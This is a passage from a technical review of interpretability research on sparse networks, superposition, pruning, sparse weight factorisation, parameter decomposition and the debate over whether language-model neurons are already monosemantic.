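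Circuits in such a model are small partly because few neurons can be active at once. The model has 40,960 neurons, but at most 40 are active at each token, so a ten-token prompt can involve no more than 400. Some of the circuits are also only one of several ways the model can reach the answer. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but deleting them left the probability of "mirror" at 90% of its original value. Korznikov and colleagues did not report the same search for a dense model. Their median of 12 also isn't comparable with Gao and colleagues' circuit sizes, because they counted neurons rather than connections.

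### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if all of these neurons were monosemantic, the model would still have superposition, because the 8,192 neurons in each layer write to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. If their output vectors have equal length, the earlier rank bound implies that the typical overlap between two of them is at least 0.06. The 67 million virtual weights between two MLPs are determined by matrices with only 4.2 million entries, and nothing in training pushes the virtual weights to zero.

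The activation limit reduces the damage from this interference. A neuron that receives only weak interference will rarely be among the eight most active, so the interference usually has no further effect. But anyone trying to work out from the weights which neurons drive which others will still find interference weights everywhere. A weight limit addresses this problem more directly, because it applies to the matrices that read from and write to the stream.

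A limit on active units also doesn't determine which units a network learns. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct one MLP's output, using the true number of units, 8,192, with eight active at a time. For the average neuron, the cosine similarity between its output vector and the closest one in the autoencoder was only 0.465. A transcoder, trained to predict the output from the MLP's input, reached 0.709. Both had the same limit as the original layer, so the difference comes from what they were trained to do.

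In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze a theoretical model of superposition. They find that sparse autoencoders in this model generally recover the true features only if those features are extremely rare. For example, if two features with opposite directions occur together, the autoencoder returns only their difference, as the two-feature toy model did.

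### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to test the conjecture that dense networks imitate larger sparse ones, because here the larger network is known. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the model's middle-layer MLP, which has 8,192 sparse neurons, given the same inputs. The dense MLP's squared error was 7.8% of the size of the target.

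They then measured which student neurons correspond to each teacher neuron. For the inputs on which a teacher neuron was active, they averaged the activation of every student neuron and scaled these averages to sum to 1. Swapping the roles of teacher and student gives $b(t_i \mid s_j)$, the share of teacher neuron $t_i$ in student neuron $s_j$. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of a typical teacher neuron's total, while it took about 150 teacher neurons to account for 80% of a student neuron's total.

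For example, one student neuron's four most influential teacher neurons respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and affect predictions of body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time. Teacher neurons that were often active together tended to share student neurons. The average distance between their distributions over student neurons was 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for pairs that tended not to be active at the same time.

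The student's weights also reflect the mixture. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher's weight vectors in proportion to their contributions:

$$\hat w_j = \sum_i b(t_i \mid s_j)\,w_i$$

The cosine similarity between this average and the student neuron's actual weight vector was typically 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This held for both incoming and outgoing weights. The result is expected if a dense weight is roughly a sum of many sparse connections, as in the account of weight superposition.

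The experiment is good evidence that compressing a wide, sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons in a model that learned its own features from text. The figure of 150 adds little because it roughly follows from the figure of 20. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons spreads over 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron is used by 160 teacher neurons on average. The 20 is more informative, since each teacher neuron could have spread over all 1,024. A cosine of 0.60 means that the predicted direction accounts for only 36% of a student vector's squared length, leaving most of it unexplained.

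The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same result, because the student learned to copy a sparse layer, not to predict text. The dense model with the same loss has the same width as the student, so a natural next step is to compare its neurons with those of the sparse layer. It is also unclear whether the student kept all the features, because an average error of 7.8% could hide the loss of many rare ones. Finally, the measurements concern neurons that mix several meanings. Demonstrating superposition in Shi and colleagues' sense would also require showing that the features' directions overlap in the student and that a decoder can still recover each feature.

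### Features hidden in small activations

An earlier attempt at sparser activations seemed to succeed and then turned out to have a loophole. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in transformer MLPs with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

where the softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. SoLU leaves a single large activation almost unchanged but shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons. For example, it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

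On its own, SoLU made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it removed this loss in performance. The researchers judged 600 neurons without knowing which model each came from, marking a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% with SoLU. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

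The normalisation step probably restored performance by allowing superposition again. It subtracts the average and rescales what is left, so it can undo SoLU's shrinking. For example, SoLU reduces the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation restores the original exactly. The researchers looked at the activations before normalisation, where such a pattern appears only as weak activity, but the next layer receives it at full strength.

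Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among about a thousand examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. The check was informal and unblinded. They have since become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, particularly when the architecture is designed to make those activations clean.

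Ordinary models show the same gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less so when judged across their full range of activations.

In a SoLU model, later rescaling can restore small activations. Korznikov and colleagues' strict limit prevents this for inactive neurons by setting their activations to exactly zero. The eight active neurons can still have weak activations with other meanings. One neuron in the paper's model responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a story reveals something surprising. At a tenth of its peak activation, it also responds to "it" in "Lily didn't like it" and to "that" in a sentence about a tired prince. For several other neurons, the published examples still fit the same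 topic at that level. A score based on the full range of activations would show which pattern is more common.

### Polysemantic neurons despite spare width

A penalty on activations can even cause features to share neurons when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. They trained a version of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features, an L1 penalty on the activations, and only one feature present at a time.

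Let $w_k$ be a feature's weight to neuron $k$. Ignoring the other features and some constants, training changes each nonzero weight at the rate

$$\frac{d|w_k|}{dt} = \bigl(1-\lVert w\rVert^2\bigr)\,|w_k| - \lambda$$

The first term comes from the reconstruction error and makes large weights grow faster than small ones. The second comes from the penalty and shrinks all weights equally. Weights below $\lambda/(1-\lVert w\rVert^2)$ therefore shrink while larger ones grow, and this threshold rises until only one weight is left. The remaining weight usually belongs to the neuron whose weight was largest at the start.

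With $m$ neurons, two features have the same winner with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them has to move. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. For $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12 = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

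For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096. The experiments roughly matched these numbers. The network would need over 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature, for the expected number of shared neurons to fall below one.

This result applies to sparse weights too. Because only one feature is present at a time, with a value of 1, the hidden activations equal that feature's weights, so the penalty on activations is also an L1 penalty on weights. The setup is therefore close to the missing experiment described earlier, which would add this penalty to the standard toy model. The main difference is that features in the standard model sometimes occur together, which favors separating them during training. How often they would separate is an open question, since an L1 penalty can also keep a pair together.

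Lecomte and colleagues found that noise can have a similar effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add that noise may affect polysemanticity and superposition in opposite ways. They estimate superposition from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activation and the layer has $N$ neurons, their measure is

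$$\psi = \frac FN, \qquad F = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr)$$

If all the shares are equal, $F$ is the number of features. Four features with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as 2.6. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered $\psi$, even though it can make neurons polysemantic by making networks store features redundantly. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with known superposition in toy models, but in real networks it depends on the autoencoder finding the right features.

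### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has coarser activation sparsity, because its router switches off whole groups of neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this should reduce superposition, because features that the router sends to different experts cannot interfere with each other. If 100 features divide evenly among four experts, the number of pairs that can interfere falls from 4,950 to 1,200.

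Their toy models had 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The mixtures had less superposition than the dense network, but their loss was higher at every feature density, although the gap in loss shrank as the number of experts grew. So the mixtures probably had less superposition at least partly because they represented fewer features, as in the two-feature example with a weight limit at fixed width.

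In a larger set of tests with ten experts per model and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts did not give a single feature its own dimension. In the other experts, the features with their own dimensions were important ones. When all features were equally important, every feature shared dimensions with others in its expert. In principle, a mixture could avoid superposition with one expert for every possible combination of features, but with 100 features and five present at a time, that would take about 75 million experts. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, without requiring features to line up with neurons, so their results don't show that single neurons are easier to interpret.

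Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that respond to specific two-word phrases. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each candidate neuron contained the phrase. In dense models, it almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a full-size mixture-of-experts model, it did in 20.1% of cases. They point out that mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons, so this comparison can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of width.

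## Looking for sparse structure in densely trained networks

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, so it would help to start from an existing dense model. One approach is to delete most of the model's weights and check whether the remaining network is easier to understand. Another is to leave the model's behaviour unchanged and look for different units with few important connections between them. Some researchers now argue that neither is necessary, because the neurons of large language models are already fairly easy to interpret.

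### Whether pruning makes a network readable

Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis with Carbin, examined pruned image classifiers with David Bau in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019). According to *Sparse but Not Simpler*, that study and a later one found that pruning did not make individual units easier to interpret.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang compared dense and pruned networks in more ways. Zhang used Wanda to delete 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, then trained the remaining weights further to recover accuracy. The dense model classified 83.7% of images correctly. The 70% sparse models stayed within a few points of that, while the 90% sparse ones fell to about 62%. Further training can change a model even without pruning, so Zhang also trained a copy of the dense model further.

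| Measure | Simpler if | Dense | Dense, trained further | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well a neuron separates one class from the others | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| The same for sparse autoencoder features | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |
| Circuit size, as a share of nodes | lower | 15.0% | see below | 15.8% | 15.8% |
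| Advantage of pixel maps over a random order | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Modularity here measures how much more cleanly the MLP weights divide into separate groups than shuffled weights with the same number of zeros. A pixel map ranks an image's pixels by their importance to the prediction. The map is good if deleting pixels in that order lowers the model's confidence faster than deleting them at random.

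Pruning simplified only the weights. The neurons became less specific to single classes, but further training without pruning had the same effect. Comparing the pruned model with only the original would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that pruning caused the change.

The circuits are the most direct test. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's own decisions about whether an image belongs to the class, with all other nodes fixed at their averages. Zhang limited the layer-norm loophole that Drori had found, and compared circuits that agreed equally well with their own models. Pruning to 70% made the circuits about 0.75 percentage points larger, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.0. In a separate comparison, further training alone added 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58. The circuits of different classes also overlapped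 slightly more in the 90% sparse models.

Counting weights instead of nodes makes the circuits in sparse models look much smaller. A dense circuit contains 22.8% of the model's weights. At 70% sparsity, a circuit contains 24.2% of the remaining 30%, or 7.3% of the original number. At 90% sparsity, it contains about 2.5% of the original number. The sparse circuits therefore have about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense one, even though they have slightly more nodes and a slightly larger share of the remaining weights. This problem with counting edges also affects Gao and colleagues' 16-fold figure.

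The circuits did capture something the model relies on. Zhang pruned the model to 70% without further training, then restored the deleted weights inside one class's dense circuit. Across all classes, this undid 93% of the damage to the correct class's log-probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators, the worst-affected class, from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

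Pruned models are also more fragile than dense ones. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse models kept about half, and the 90% sparse models kept almost none. This fragility may make pruned circuits look larger than they are. In a smaller test that replaced deleted nodes' activations with those from other images, the circuits at 70% sparsity were still larger than the dense ones, but those at 90% showed no clear difference.

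Zhang's explanation is that training can organise a computation around sparse weights, whereas pruning removes weights after dense training has organised it. If so, the share of zero weights doesn't fully explain the small circuits in Gao and colleagues' models. Zhang did not test any of the sparse vision transformers that other researchers have trained from scratch, so the difference could also come from the architecture or the task. Even the dense circuits have about 11,000 of the 74,160 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

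### Factoring a matrix into two sparse ones

Pruning keeps the original units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead put new units in the middle of each weight matrix. Their method approximates a dense matrix $W$ by a product $BA$ of two sparse matrices. In the notation used here for layers, it looks for

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - BAx\rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K$$

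where the average is over the layer's inputs on a sample of text. Row $i$ of $A$ determines what new unit $i$ reads, and column $i$ of $B$ determines where it writes.

SparseGPT minimises the same kind of error, but it has to set entries of $W$ itself to zero. A product of sparse matrices can be dense. For example, a unit connected to 40 inputs and 40 outputs fills 1,600 entries of $W$ with only 80 weights. Similarly, a single unit could express the rule that Turner and colleagues discussed, that tokens ending a word precede tokens beginning one. With 1,000 tokens in each category, this would take 2,000 weights instead of a million.

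The method has four steps:

1. Hold $B$ fixed and improve $A$ by least squares, keeping only its largest entries. Then hold $A$ fixed and do the same for $B$. Repeat.
2. Freeze $A$ and the positions of the nonzero weights in $B$, and readjust the remaining values in $B$.
3. Rank the new units by their estimated effect on a task.
4. Keep the top $k$ units and fix the others at their averages, to test whether those $k$ are sufficient. Then do the reverse, to test whether they are necessary.

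Yan and colleagues first applied this to one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. The factors had half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix and came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while a transcoder needed about a million. On four tasks, including a two-name task similar to Drori's, circuits built from the new units also had markedly fewer edges than circuits built from transcoders with matching overall loss. The results were similar for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

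Some of the advantage in edges arises automatically because each unit has fewer connections. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a densely connected unit has 3,840 edges. Yan and colleagues factored this matrix in all 12 layers and obtained 9,208 units, or about 767 per layer. The factors had half the original number of weights, so each unit averages about 1,540 edges. A circuit of these units would therefore have about 2.5 times fewer edges than a circuit with the same number of dense units. This affects their comparison with two exact but dense factorisations, both of which needed more edges. It doesn't explain why the method also needed fewer units than the transcoders. Still, a unit with 1,540 connections is hard for a person to read.

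Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. Errors accumulated across layers, giving a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero values on another 16 million tokens, without moving the zeros, reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The 16 million tokens do not include the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2.

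On two of the four tasks, the two models had circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it. This is weak evidence about Gao and colleagues' models, because the model in this comparison was only about 68% sparse and had no limit on its activations.

The new units are not always simple. Yan and colleagues examined six highly ranked units in a circuit that picks a later year than the one in the text, and associated four of them with numbers, quantities or measurements. Other units interacted through the MLP's nonlinearity, and the researchers warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

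The sparsity of $B$ also depends on the residual stream's basis. The new units write to individual channels of the stream, so rotating it would generally make $B$ dense without changing what the model computes. The factorisation also has only 767 units per layer, fewer than the stream's 768 dimensions. If the stream represents many more features than it has dimensions, most units would have to serve several features, so this factorisation cannot be the wider sparse network that Elhage and colleagues imagined. It does show that a densely trained model can have a good sparse approximation that neither pruning nor counting near-zero weights would reveal.

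### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition allows more parts than dimensions. It writes the weights as a sum

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + \dots$$

in which each part is simple, for example a matrix of rank one, and only a few parts matter on any given input. The parts can be dense. Sparsity here means that the network uses few parts at a time, which is closer to activation sparsity than to zeros in the weights.

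*Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution episode with the researcher Lee Sharkey, gives a reason to split up weights instead of activations. Some networks represent the days of the week in a plane, where a rotation turns each day into the next. A list of seven separate features would leave out this arrangement, which the network may depend on.

The two-feature toy model shows what a decomposition should find. Its weights are $[1, -1]$, with no zeros and both features on one unit. They split into

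$$[1, -1] = [1, 0] + [0, -1]$$

Suppose only the first feature is present, and we multiply the second part by any number $r$ between 0 and 1. The hidden unit is still $x_1$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) = x_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-r x_1) = 0$. Both are correct, so only the first part is needed for this input. We could split a layer with 100 features in 20 dimensions into 100 parts in the same way, and about two of them would be needed for a given input if each feature had a density of 0.02.

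In a real network, the parts have to be learned. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output. It then trains the parts so that the few with the largest contributions can produce the output by themselves. The method worked on toy models but required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

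Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced later that year, trains a function $g_c(x)$ to predict how necessary part $c$ is on input $x$, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each part by

$$g_c(x) + \bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with $g_c = 1$ therefore stays unchanged, while a part with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength, and the output should stay the same in both cases. A penalty keeps the values of $g_c$ small. This avoids relying on gradients to estimate importance, but random multipliers can miss a harmful combination of parts. That is the reason for the adversarial version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

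Yan and colleagues tried the 2026 method on a single GPT-2 matrix. When they trained the parts to preserve the whole model's predictions, as the method normally does, the loss improved slowly and levelled off too high for a fair comparison of circuits. When they trained the parts to preserve the matrix's own output, the loss was low enough, but the circuits had many more edges than those from sparse factors. Counting edges puts the method at a disadvantage, because the method does not encourage zeros within a part. The results show that the method is harder to apply to one matrix at a time, but not that its parts are harder to understand.

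If parameter decomposition can be made to work on large models, weights could be readable without containing many zeros. Sparse training would then be one way to make the parts easy to find. However, the interference weights in the residual stream would remain.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

All these methods assume that a dense model's own neurons are poor units for circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked neurons and sparse autoencoder features by their estimated effect on this preference, then measured how much of the preference remained when they fixed all but the top-ranked ones at their average values.

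Earlier work had underestimated neurons because it measured the MLP's output, which is already in the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations one step earlier, before the second matrix, where each number belongs to a single neuron. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features closed with a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the given input. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough to reproduce almost the whole preference, and ablating them removed almost all of it.

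Some of these neurons have recognisable roles. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were important for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

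The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement, the best method needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to keep just over 80% of the preference. Identifying the important neurons therefore leaves much to learn about how they work together. If the result holds for other tasks, it weakens the case for using sparse weights to get small sets of neurons, but not for using them to get few connections.

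A circuit can also be small even if its neurons have several meanings. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can be part of a small circuit for cats, because its response to cars never matters on that task. Arora and colleagues add that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The dispute over clean neurons

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Cammarata argues that superposition did not cause the polysemantic neurons in the early models that researchers studied. He had helped write *Zoom In*, which made neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings.

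The main new evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and leaves the details to a companion paper.

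Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the model's 307,200 neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now believes about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. An explanation can correctly identify a neuron's main meaning and still predict its activations poorly, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% partly reflects an easier standard.

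Cammarata explains neurons that seem polysemantic through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron keeps adding new meanings that derive from its original one. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that both contained "pr" words.

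He now describes 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. One can check these predictions on new images, so they are better evidence than a label alone. But the images that Olah and colleagues generated for this neuron contained whiskers and shiny bonnets, which wouldn't be necessary to activate a pure V detector. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

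Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports the further objection that it is hard to guarantee a complete picture even if one understands some of what a neuron does. For instance, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when active alongside a neuron for socks.

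The toy models support Nanda's objection to the definition. Two features stored in opposite directions on one neuron are the simplest case of superposition, but an audit of poles would count that neuron as clean because each pole represents only one feature. The audit also allows for offshoots and some other uses of weak activations. In the absolute-value network, many neurons' strong activations were much cleaner than their weak ones. A result of 90% is therefore compatible with a good deal of superposition. A stricter audit would test whether each description predicts the neuron's full range of activations on new text, and whether the meanings that share a neuron are more similar than randomly chosen ones.

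Even if every neuron were interpretable, the weights would not be sparse. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons that write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap, which causes interference in the virtual weights between layers. Sparse training could therefore still make the connections between neurons easier to trace, even if it were no longer needed to make the neurons themselves interpretable.

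Recursive generalization would also change how to interpret the small weights. If neurons combine unrelated features because there are too few neurons, many small weights are side effects that a wider network could set to zero. But if neurons combine related meanings because the network treats them as similar, some of those weights help it generalize from one meaning to another. Forcing them to zero would then remove useful generalization, and a sparse model might need extra neurons to learn separately for each meaning what a dense model learns once.
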